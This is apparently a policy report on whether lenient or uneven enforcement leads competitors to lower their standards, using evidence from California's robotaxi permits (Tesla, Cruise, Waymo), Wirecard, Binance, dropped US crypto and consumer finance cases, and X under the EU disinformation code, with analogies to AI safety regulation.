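The DMV said in January 2022 that it was reconsidering Tesla's classification, but it did not then require the permits. In July 2025 Tesla started a ride service called Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area, with human drivers using Full Self-Driving. Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). The service runs on a limousine permit and is exempt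 from the reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles.

The reason Tesla keeps drivers in these cars is disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, says the company doesn't want to give the DMV the data that a higher level would require. The software may also not be ready for the Bay Area. Lambert reports that Tesla's driverless service in other states keeps to small zones and low-speed routes and largely avoids highways.

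### Five years over two product names

The DMV did pursue Tesla over its advertising. It began investigating in May 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022, accusing Tesla of misleading customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla replied that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, respectively, and had done nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes the company as saying it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval". Tesla also invoked its right to free speech.

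So an enforcer's silence can lower the perceived risk of a penalty, and the spared company may also cite that silence in court as permission.

Despite this argument, an administrative law judge who heard the case in July 2025 found Tesla's marketing misleading and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency permanently set aside the proposed manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla responded that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

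In February 2026 Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing, and the DMV dropped the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to Full Self-Driving. It still sued to overturn the ruling, complaining that the state had portrayed the company as a fraud (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

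Tesla complied four years and nine months after the investigation began, and it never lost a day of sales. Another carmaker would have learned that the DMV eventually makes companies change their wording, but that a company can keep using the wording for years before then.

The case also made it awkward for the DMV to demand permits. Its lawyers had to show that Tesla's cars could not drive themselves, but to bring the cars under the permit rules, they would have to argue that the same cars were autonomous. They could defend both positions if the software is an unreliable prototype of a Level 4 system, but most lawyers would prefer not to have to explain that to a judge.

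### Cruise and the all-or-nothing penalty

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that the DMV had only ever taken formal action against two companies under the permit rules. One was Pony.ai, a small developer whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The DMV swiftly took away its permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rare rounding error in the software, which the company fixed at once.

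The other was Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which the DMV at first treated more gently than it had treated Pony.ai after a single collision with a sign. In August 2023, days after the CPUC had let Cruise offer paid rides around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The department's only available penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, which it evidently thought too drastic for a large service already carrying passengers.

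On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began, and took away its driverless permits later that month. Cruise never got them back, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had stopped funding the service after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise also paid $1.5 million to settle a federal safety case over incomplete crash reports, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one.

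The two fines totaled $2 million, so losing the permit was the penalty that mattered. The obvious lesson for competitors was to show regulators the whole video. The case is some evidence that permits can make an enforcer's threats more credible, but only against companies that need them. Tesla's driver assistance business, for example, had no such permit for the DMV to take away.

General Motors still uses Cruise's technology to improve Super Cruise, its Level 2 system for private cars. Technology developed under California's strictest scrutiny is therefore now in a product that the permit rules don't cover.

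### New rules and an old gap

The DMV's regulations of April 28, 2026 added penalties between a warning and a ban. The agency can now shrink a company's fleet, restrict where and when its cars operate, or require a person in each car. Permit applicants must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the safety case must cover at least 14 subjects.

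Since July 1, 2026, police officers who see an autonomous car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", to which the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The Assembly's paper points out that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The officer leaves the notice in the car and the manufacturer passes it to the DMV, so the department might never learn of a violation if the company lost the paperwork. The regulations also set no penalty, however many notices a company receives. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a separate law will allow fines of up to $10,000 from 2028 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

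California's definition of an autonomous vehicle now includes the phrase "designed with the goal of" operating at Level 3 or above. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* allows the department to rely on media reports, other agencies' findings and the manufacturer's demonstrations when deciding whether a car qualifies. This brings the regulations closer to Widen and Koopman's view, although the definition also requires the car to be capable of operating without human monitoring. Tesla's Bay Area service was still running as Level 2 in October.

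Regulators have treated Waymo, the largest company in the permit system, both leniently and strictly. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The DMV took no formal action in the following six months. On August 14, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area and a new vehicle model.

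On November 11, 2026, however, the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's earlier corrections had not stopped its cars from entering construction zones. The company stressed that nobody had been hurt in the Highway 101 incident. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it also paused freeway driving elsewhere in the country, where it had been using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

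The DMV lacked a limited penalty like a freeway ban when it dealt with Cruise. In Waymo's case, such a ban changed the company's conduct beyond California. Three weeks is too short to tell whether competitors have changed theirs. A Tesla with a driver behind the wheel can still use Full Self-Driving on the same freeways.

### Did permit holders cut back?

The number of companies with a permit to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, but this decline is not evidence that companies lowered their standards. Most of the well-known departures had commercial causes. Uber and Lyft sold their self-driving units, Apple cancelled its car, and Argo AI closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

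The remaining companies now test more. Permit holders logged about 2.9 million test miles in the year to November 2019, before Tesla released its test version of Full Self-Driving to customers, and more than 9 million in the year to November 2025. Nearly half of the miles in the later period were driven with nobody at the wheel. These figures exclude Waymo's commercial driving.

Test mileage is a weak measure of a safety norm, though, because companies need to test to get their products working. Required reports are not much better, since a company that stopped filing them could lose its permit. Voluntary reporting is a fairer test. The 2018 regulations did not require companies with a deployment permit to send the DMV their crash reports, but according to the Assembly's paper, they kept sending them. Federal rules required much the same information, so the extra report took little effort,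 but the companies had not stopped sending it in response to Tesla's exemption.

In September 2024 Waymo began publishing crash rates for its driverless cars alongside estimates for human drivers, with data that outsiders can download, although no law required it to. Cruise had lost its permits less than a year earlier, and Waymo depended on public trust, so it had good reason to look open. Its figures were also favourable, which made publishing them good advertising.

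Waymo also tried to change the rules for its competitor, Tesla. According to Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025), Waymo proposed that Level 2 ride services file the same quarterly reports as autonomous ones, which Tesla called burdensome. Electrek also reports that Waymo wanted to stop Level 2 services from using terms such as "robotaxi" and "self-driving", and that Tesla and Lyft argued their Level 2 cars did not belong in the autonomous vehicle rules.

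Companies that see a competitor escape a rule can therefore lobby to have the rule extended to that competitor, rather than copy it or carry on at a disadvantage. OpenAI did much the same when it asked California to widen SB 53 after the Hugging Face break-in. Lobbying is easier when a regulator is already rewriting its rules, as the CPUC was.

Waymo has not always supported disclosure. It at first claimed that data about its cars that stalled during the San Francisco power cut was confidential. Baker records that when the CPUC asked whether companies in its pilot programmes should disclose more about where and in what conditions their cars operate, Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen joined Tesla in saying that no new disclosure was necessary. Tesla went further, arguing that the information contained trade secrets.

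### Did other carmakers copy Tesla?

Other carmakers sell Level 2 systems. General Motors introduced Super Cruise in 2017, and Ford followed with BlueCruise in 2021. Both let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, and neither needs an autonomous vehicle permit.

These are poor examples of contagion. A system that works only on mapped highways and depends on an attentive driver is Level 2 on almost any reading, so the companies weren't exploiting an ambiguity. General Motors also released Super Cruise three years before Tesla's city-street system reached customers. From the start, Super Cruise used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, a stricter safeguard than the steering-wheel pressure Tesla still relied on.

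Carmakers also had an economic reason to favour Level 2. When Ford gave up on Argo AI, it said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off, and moved money into driver assistance it could sell sooner. A Level 2 system needs no remote operators and leaves legal responsibility mostly with the driver. Those advantages would have existed even if the DMV had forced Tesla into the permit system in 2020.

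China offers a rough comparison, because its carmakers face similar technical problems but answer to different regulators. XPeng began offering assisted driving on city streets there in 2022, also as Level 2. XPeng may have copied Tesla's product, but California's treatment of Tesla can hardly explain the choice of Level 2, because XPeng had no reason to care about a California permit. Lambert (2026) reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen had started Level 3 tests in Hefei. In California, too, one company holds a permit to sell a Level 3 system. Some carmakers evidently accept the extra scrutiny when they think customers will pay for the higher level.

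A permit holder that relabelled a Level 4 prototype as Level 2 to avoid reporting would be better evidence of imitation. Uber tried something like this in 2016, but there has been no prominent example since Tesla released Full Self-Driving to customers. Tesla's product names did not catch on widely either. When the DMV ruled against Tesla in 2025, the DMV's director said other carmakers had managed to take the steps the agency was asking of Tesla.

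### What crash reports and safety reports disclose

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required crash reports since June 2021. Unlike California's permit rules, its order covers Level 2 as well as higher levels, although companies have to report a wider range of crashes for the higher levels. The difference between the two kinds of service is clearest in California:

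| Information | Driverless service with permits, such as Waymo's | Level 2 service with drivers, such as Tesla's |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, to NHTSA | Serious crashes and many minor ones | Serious crashes only |
| Miles driven and cars stuck in traffic, to the DMV | Required | Not required |
| Safety case, to the DMV | Required for a permit since April 2026 | Not required |
| Quarterly data on autonomous rides, to the CPUC | Required | Not required |

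NHTSA's first release of crash data, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 driver-assistance systems over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, Honda for 90 and Subaru for 10. Companies whose vehicles had higher levels of automation reported 130 crashes, including 62 from Waymo. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these numbers. Tesla's cars transmit data automatically after a crash, while many other manufacturers learned of crashes only when an owner complained. Tesla looked worst while having the best information about its crashes, and AI developers that monitor their agents closely face the same problem.

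Later totals are no easier to interpret. Autonomous vehicle companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the Assembly's paper. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, of which seven were serious, and two deaths. Waymo's rapid growth probably explains much of the recent number. Without the miles driven by each company, nobody can tell from the count whether the industry has become more dangerous or is reporting crashes more openly.

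The contents of the reports are more revealing, because a company can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of them as confidential business information. Tesla does this routinely. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's filing on the Missouri crash stated that driver assistance had been on but redacted the details. Tesla did the same after one of its cars crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo generally leaves its crash descriptions public, although it could have followed Tesla's example at no legal risk. Its choice is some of the better evidence against contagion.

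Enforcement of the federal order appears uneven. Cruise paid its $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its reports. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months late, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection. But late reports and misleading reports are different offences, so the comparison doesn't establish favouritism.

Voluntary safety reports provide less evidence for comparison. NHTSA has encouraged developers to publish self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it doesn't approve or comment on them, and according to Inside Global Tech, manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions. Only 16 companies had published a self-assessment when the National Transportation Safety Board finished its investigation of the Uber crash in November 2019. The practice was already weak before Tesla released Full Self-Driving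 to its customers, so regulators' treatment of Tesla can't have been the cause. California now requires developers to submit a safety case with the evidence that most of these reports lacked.

Robotaxi companies also had little to gain from copying Tesla. Their business depends on removing the driver, and in California a company can't do that while calling its cars Level 2. Tesla's exemption saved it paperwork, but it still had to pay a person to sit in every Bay Area car. By contrast, an AI developer that skips a safety test can usually still sell the same model to the same customers, and can do so sooner.

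## The evidence from financial technology

Financial technology is closer to AI than robotaxis are, because a crypto exchange that skips identity checks can still sell its service. The industry also provides examples of three kinds of leniency. German officials protected the payment company Wirecard from its critics. American prosecutors punished the crypto exchange Binance, but President Trump later pardoned its founder. Starting in 2025, US agencies dropped cases against much of the crypto and consumer finance industries, which was closer to a general withdrawal than to uneven enforcement.

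### How Germany protected Wirecard

On January 30, 2019, the Financial Times reported suspicions that a senior Wirecard executive in Singapore had used forged contracts. Wirecard's shares fell about 40% in just over two weeks. On February 18, BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard (bets that its share price would fall) for two months. Germany had never before imposed such a ban for a single company. In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists for suspected market manipulation.

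Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Prosecutors later dropped the case against the journalists, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021).

*Sondervotum, Kapitel A* (2021) is a dissenting report by three opposition parties, the FDP, Linke and Grüne, on the German parliament's inquiry into Wirecard. It describes how Munich prosecutors passed on a claim from Wirecard itself that the news agency Bloomberg was demanding €6 million to stay out of a press campaign against the company. A BaFin official testified that she did not think the short-selling ban would have happened without this information. Specialists at Germany's central bank opposed the ban, but the bank's leadership withheld the specialists' opinion.

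The three parties say that investors took the ban as a sign that Wirecard was sound, and that Wirecard used this to raise more money. The parties were campaigning against the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, in an election that year, so they had a motive to make the ban look as damaging as possible. But Insurance Journal (2021) also reported that the ban added credibility to Wirecard's claim that others were manipulating its shares.

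Investors had other reasons for confidence. A fund manager at Union Investment told the inquiry about Wirecard's strong sales, its firm denials and the clean audits from the accounting firm EY. Most of the analysts on a list submitted to the inquiry still recommended buying the shares in the spring of 2020, a year after the ban expired.

BaFin's former head of securities supervision, Elisabeth Roegele, said that the agency had never meant to take Wirecard's side. Three days before its ban on short-selling Wirecard shares, BaFin had asked for an examination of the company's accounts, but she said the law stopped it from announcing this. The opposition parties dispute her reading of the law. Either way, investors saw BaFin act against Wirecard's critics and could not see that it was also checking the company.

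The ban is a poor explanation for EY's mistakes. EY signed off Wirecard's 2018 accounts on April 24, 2019, two weeks after BaFin's complaint against the journalists, but it had also given the company clean audits in each of the previous five years. The accounting firm KPMG began a special investigation that October, when BaFin's public position had hardly changed. KPMG insisted on seeing solid evidence of Wirecard's customers and bank balances, and its April 2020 report helped cause the company's collapse. KPMG had no earlier Wirecard audits to defend, which probably mattered more than anything BaFin had done.

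Commerzbank also continued its checks. On February 26, 2019, eight days after the ban, it sent the authorities a list of 345 suspicious payments, 343 of them to accounts at Wirecard's banking subsidiary. At the time, an analyst in the bank's research department was promoting Wirecard's shares to investors. The ban may have encouraged the analyst, but it evidently did not stop the bank's compliance staff from reporting Wirecard.

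The Wirecard case shows that an enforcer can mislead investors by protecting a company, but not that competitors lowered their standards. No comparable accounting fraud has come to light at another German payment company. A competitor would also have had little reason to expect the same protection, because Wirecard belonged to the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and politicians promoted it as a national technology champion.

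### What the inquiries changed

The EU's financial markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), investigated how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined company accounts first, and Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, could step in if there were serious doubts. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) concluded that both had enough skilled staff. But despite warnings in the press, the panel failed to select Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination, and BaFin did not ask it to examine them. The two bodies also disagreed about whose job it was to pursue fraud.

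ESMA criticised BaFin for reporting to the Finance Ministry so often and in such detail, sometimes before BaFin had acted. This created a risk of political influence, although ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had exerted any. Some BaFin employees who gathered information about market abuse had also traded in Wirecard securities. ESMA had itself approved the 2019 ban on short positions, so it was not an entirely detached critic, and its review concentrated on the supervision of accounts.

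Lawmakers were harsher, describing the affair as a "collective oversight failure" in which officials had investigated critics instead of Wirecard's executives (Euronews, 2021). The government conceded part of this in testimony recorded in the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/42* (2021), acknowledging that Germany's laws, rules and institutions had been unable to prevent the fraud.

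A 2021 reform law abolished the two-stage system and put BaFin in sole charge of examining accounts. It gave the agency stronger investigative powers and let it announce that it was examining a named company, so BaFin can no longer cite secrecy as the reason it shows only one side of its work. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies.

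ESMA checked on progress in 2024 and announced that Germany had substantially revised and strengthened its supervision of financial reporting (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke* notes that ESMA still wanted BaFin to be more independent of the government and to have stricter disclosure rules for its employees' trades.

### Binance's penalty and its founder's pardon

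Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to running without proper controls against money laundering, operating without a licence and violating US sanctions. It agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion and to accept two outside firms to monitor its compliance and report to the government, one for three years and the other for five. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, resigned, paid a $50 million fine and served a four-month prison sentence in 2024.

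Trump pardoned Zhao on October 23, 2025. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted him as part of a "war on cryptocurrency". Critics pointed to Binance's business links with World Liberty Financial, a crypto company part-owned by the Trump family. An Abu Dhabi investment firm had used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance.

Zhao had already served his prison sentence when he was pardoned, and the pardon left the company's guilty plea in place. A rival exchange that looked only at the money would conclude that breaking the rules had still cost Binance billions, but its founder might conclude that a founder's conviction can be pardoned if he has access to the president, and only then.

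Binance remained bound by the settlement after the pardon. In October 2026 the head of the Justice Department's criminal division confirmed that officials were examining whether the company had breached the agreement or violated sanctions on Iran, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Prosecutors had applied in September to seize $61 million that they say came from black-market sales of Iranian oil and passed through Binance. They have not accused Binance or its employees of wrongdoing, and the investigation may end without charges.

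Political pressure may have played a part. In June, Senate Democrats had asked the Treasury and the Justice Department for updates on their oversight of Binance, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*. They cited reports of sanctions evasion and of the company's ties to members of the administration.

The evidence on Binance's compliance since the pardon is mixed. In July, PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Binance had changed how it cooperates with police, which annoyed investigators. In December, International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) described company records showing that Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed an executive and referred the matter to the Justice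 Department. That may indicate slow controls, but Binance did eventually make the referral.

Binance has also added a safeguard. It worked for three weeks with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material online. The charity's 27 alerts helped Binance identify about 1,000 users linked to suspicious digital wallets. EconoTimes' *Binance Uses Daily Wallet Alerts to Block Payments* stresses that this does not prove those users committed crimes. The monitors would know more about the overall direction, but they report to the government in confidence.

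### Did rival exchanges change?

The exchange KuCoin began requiring identity checks from new customers in the summer of 2023, months before Binance's guilty plea. Prosecutors said KuCoin acted only after learning of a criminal investigation into its own conduct. This timing fits specific deterrence better than general deterrence, although KuCoin may also have been reacting to the lawsuit that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, had filed against Binance that March.

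OKX, another large exchange, pleaded guilty in February 2025 to running an unlicensed business and paid more than $500 million. Prosecutors said it had continued to serve American customers unlawfully into early 2024, after Binance's record penalty, which suggests that the penalty did not immediately deter OKX.

Clemency was also uneven. In March 2025 Trump pardoned the founders of the exchange BitMEX and, unusually, the company that owned it, which had been fined $100 million for inadequate controls against money laundering. He did not pardon the exchanges KuCoin and OKX, which had pleaded guilty to a related offence earlier that year.

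Any effect of Zhao's pardon on rivals would be hard to isolate. Six months earlier, in April 2025, the Justice Department had disbanded its specialist crypto unit and told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges for their customers' crimes or for unintentional regulatory violations. An exchange that relaxed its checks at the end of 2025 might have been responding to those instructions rather than to the pardon.

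American officials still acted against some exchanges. According to Basis Desk's *Binance Blocks MEXC Transfers Ahead of US Sanctions* (2026), Binance halted transfers to its competitor MEXC in November 2026, four weeks before a US ban on dealings between MEXC and American financial institutions was due to begin. The article is AI-written and so a weak source. If it is right, Binance reacted quickly to a measure against another exchange, but it had its own reason to, since handling MEXC's money could have got Binance into trouble.

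### The dropped crypto cases

Companies that trade securities, such as shares and bonds, must normally register with the SEC, the US securities regulator. Under its former chairman, Gary Gensler, the SEC argued that many crypto assets were also securities, and sued exchanges that had not registered. After Gensler left in January 2025, the agency dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, on February 27, and soon abandoned its cases against Kraken and Binance. It also closed investigations of several other crypto companies.

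The SEC said that it was dropping the Coinbase case to help it rethink its approach to crypto, and that it had not reconsidered the merits of its claims. Rivals learned much more from this explanation than they would have from silence. They had no reason to think that Coinbase had won a special favour, and could expect the same treatment for similar conduct.

The clearest change in products involved staking, in which customers lock up their crypto to help run a blockchain and receive a reward. Kraken stopped offering staking in the US in February 2023, when it paid the SEC $30 million to settle a case. It resumed the service in 39 states and territories on January 30, 2025, ten days after Gensler's departure. Kraken did this before the SEC had dropped any cases, so it was probably acting on what it expected from the new leadership.

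State enforcers provide a rough comparison group. Ten states brought their own cases over Coinbase's staking service in June 2023. Several, but not all, dropped them after the SEC withdrew. By October 2025 Coinbase offered staking in 46 states, while new staking remained unavailable in California, Maryland, New Jersey and Wisconsin. The company, the product and the federal policy were the same everywhere, so the difference came from the states.

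This is good evidence that companies adjust quickly to enforcement, but it doesn't show that safety declined, since the SEC's new leadership considered staking a legitimate service and wanted companies to offer it. A better test of safety would compare customers' losses in the states that kept their cases with losses in the states that dropped them, although a fall in crypto prices can wipe out savings even when a company has followed every rule.

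While some states kept existing cases open, Oregon filed a new one in April 2025, suing Coinbase for selling unregistered securities. Its attorney general said that states had to fill the gap left by federal enforcers. Coinbase called the suit a copy of the case the SEC had just dropped. The federal withdrawal left companies that operate nationwide facing several smaller state enforcers instead of a single federal one.

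### Making rules through enforcement

Supporters of the SEC's withdrawal say the agency had been making rules by suing people. The usual test for a security comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves. Under that test, an arrangement is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The test is hard to apply to digital tokens, and judges have disagreed about it. In July 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple had not sold securities when it sold its token anonymously on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning.

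Companies had asked for clearer rules. Coinbase formally petitioned the SEC for them in 2022, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court found that the agency had not adequately explained its refusal. Registration was not easy either. Robinhood, a trading app, said it had spent 16 months trying to register its crypto business before the SEC ended the discussions.

The earlier enforcement was uneven too, and dropping cases that should never have been brought can make enforcement fairer. In 2018 a senior SEC official said in a speech that ether, the second-largest crypto asset, was not a security. Two years later the agency sued Ripple over a rival token. It allowed Coinbase to go public in 2021, then sued the company in 2023 over a business the agency had known about. It did not sue the founder of FTX, an exchange that misused billions of dollars of customers' money, until after the exchange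 had collapsed.

This argument is strong but incomplete. US law lets agencies develop policy through individual cases, and no rule could anticipate every new token. The judge in the Coinbase case had allowed most of the SEC's claims to proceed, finding that the transactions fitted comfortably within the existing test, so a company could object to the test without being confused by it.

Dropping the cases also created a new inequality. Kraken had paid $30 million and closed its American staking service for nearly two years, while Coinbase had kept its service running, fought the SEC in court and paid the agency nothing. The SEC treated the two companies alike from 2025 onwards, but Kraken could not recover the lost time. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it is better to fight a regulator until the next election than to settle early.

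### The consumer cases

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces federal rules on loans, bank accounts and payments. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, ordered employees to stop most of their work, and the bureau began to drop lawsuits. In December 2024 it had sued Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, and three of those banks, accusing them of failing to protect customers from fraud that caused losses of more than $870 million over seven years. It dropped the case in March 2025.

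On March 28, 2025, the bureau also announced that it would not prioritise enforcement of certain rules. One of these, due to take effect two days later, stopped payday lenders from continuing to try to take money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts. Because nobody had yet enforced this part of the rule, there is no earlier period of enforcement to compare lenders' behaviour with.

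Refunds are easier to trace. In November 2024 Navy Federal, the country's largest credit union, agreed to return more than $80 million to customers over surprise overdraft fees. The bureau ended the order in July 2025, which removed the legal duty to pay. Those customers lost protection directly, regardless of how competitors interpreted the decision. The decision also treated Navy Federal better than companies that had promptly refunded their customers under similar orders.

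Complaints are a less useful measure. The CFPB received about 1.7 million in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024, so they had nearly doubled before the withdrawal began. Most concerned credit reports, and credit repair companies file some of them in bulk. A further rise in 2025 would be weak evidence that banks or payment companies had started to behave worse.

New York took up some of the cases the CFPB had dropped. Its attorney general sued Capital One over savings accounts in May 2025 and Zelle's operator that August. The state can seek compensation only for New Yorkers, whereas the federal cases covered customers nationwide. A general federal withdrawal can therefore produce uneven enforcement between states.

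The bureau's defenders have a reasonable case here too. Federal law clearly requires banks to refund payments a customer did not authorise, but banks argued that it does not cover payments a fraudster tricked the customer into making. The bureau's leaders said they would concentrate on clear harm to identifiable people and avoid duplicating the states' work. Those priorities could justify dropping the Zelle case, but they are a weaker reason for releasing Navy Federal, which had already agreed to repay identifiable customers.

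### Policy or favour?

A new government may lawfully decide that its predecessor's enforcement was mistaken. If it explains the change, applies it to every company in the same position and tries to write clearer rules, the companies that benefit have not received special treatment. Most of the SEC's dropped registration cases fit this description reasonably well. The crypto industry had donated heavily to Trump's campaign and inauguration, but an industry's donations can buy a general policy that does not favour any one firm.

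The SEC's request to pause its case against the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun is harder to explain in this way. The agency had accused him of selling unregistered securities, but also of fraud, including fake trades that made a token look popular, and a new view of registration does not excuse fake trading. Sun invested $75 million in World Liberty Financial around the time Trump returned to office. In February 2025 the SEC asked the court to pause the case to allow settlement talks. Such talks are common, and the timing alone does not prove that Sun's investment influenced the agency.

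Enforcement can be lawful and still uneven. Zhao's pardon was lawful, because the US Constitution gives the president almost unlimited power to pardon federal crimes, but it applied to only one person. A general change can also benefit a well-connected company. In May 2025 Congress cancelled a rule that would have let the CFPB supervise large payment apps, while Elon Musk's social network, X, was preparing its own payment service. Musk, then a government adviser, had called for the bureau's abolition. But the change also freed Apple, Google and PayPal from the same supervision.

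### Voluntary practices after the withdrawal

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, several exchanges began to publish "proof of reserves", evidence that they held the assets they owed to customers. These reports may leave out some of an exchange's debts. No US law required them, but Binance and OKX continued to publish them in 2025, even as federal agencies were dropping crypto cases.

Banks kept a popular voluntary measure too. Capital One and Citibank stopped charging overdraft fees in 2022, under pressure from the CFPB and from competitors. In 2025 Congress cancelled a federal rule that would have cut these fees at large banks, but neither bank brought them back that year. Publishing reserve reports and dropping overdraft fees both help to attract customers, who can look for a report or notice a fee on a bank statement. Customers have no similar way to check how carefully an exchange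 answers police requests, and investigators say Binance has become less helpful with those.

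## The evidence from social media moderation

Social media is a harder test than crypto of whether a voluntary safety practice survives after a competitor drops it. Crypto exchanges kept publishing their reserves partly because customers liked to see them, whereas many social media users resent the removal of false or abusive posts. The records are also unusually good, because the companies gave the European Union a written list of their promises and filed a new one when the law changed.

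### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is a set of commitments that companies first agreed on in 2018 and strengthened in 2022, according to the European Commission. The 2022 version contains 132 measures, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, and each company chooses which to adopt. The measures include working with independent fact-checkers, disclosing who pays for political advertisements and giving data to researchers. At first, a company that broke its commitments risked little more than embarrassment.

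That changed on July 1, 2025, when the code became an official code of conduct under the EU's Digital Services Act. Independent auditors now check every year whether the largest platforms are keeping the commitments they chose. A platform can still leave the code or adopt fewer measures, but according to Democracy Reporting International, it must then show that its alternatives reduce the risks at least as well. If a platform adheres fully to the code, the European Commission may treat that as an appropriate way of reducing the risks.

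SB 53 gives AI developers' safety frameworks legal weight in a similar way.

### X leaves the code

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff within days. Australia's online safety regulator later reported, from the company's own figures, that Twitter had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide and its safety engineers by 80%. In May 2023 Twitter, which Musk soon renamed X, left the EU's disinformation code. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the company could not escape its legal duties under the Digital Services Act, which would begin in August.

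X broke no law by leaving the voluntary code, so the Commission had nothing to punish yet. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X in December 2023 (So, 2025, *Social media platform X fined €120 million for European Union regulation violation*). It published preliminary findings against the company in July 2024 and fined it €120 million on December 5, 2025. The fine, the first under the DSA, came 30 months after X left the code and about 27 months after the DSA's duties took effect.

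Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three grounds for the fine: X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account, its public record of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted data. The fine had little to do with disinformation. The Commission had also been investigating how X dealt with illegal posts and manipulation, but it did not rule on those issues in this decision.

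For most of those 27 months, rivals could see the case moving slowly forward, which should have kept their estimate of the risk of a penalty fairly high. The size of the fine may have reassured them more than the delay did. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and noted that the Commission had not based it on the revenues of Musk's other businesses.

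The Commission fined X and closed a case against TikTok on the same day. Both cases involved the duty to keep a public record of advertisements. TikTok paid no fine because it had offered binding commitments to fix the problem. The Commission treated the two companies differently under the same rule, but any competitor could understand why and follow TikTok's example.

### Washington takes X's side

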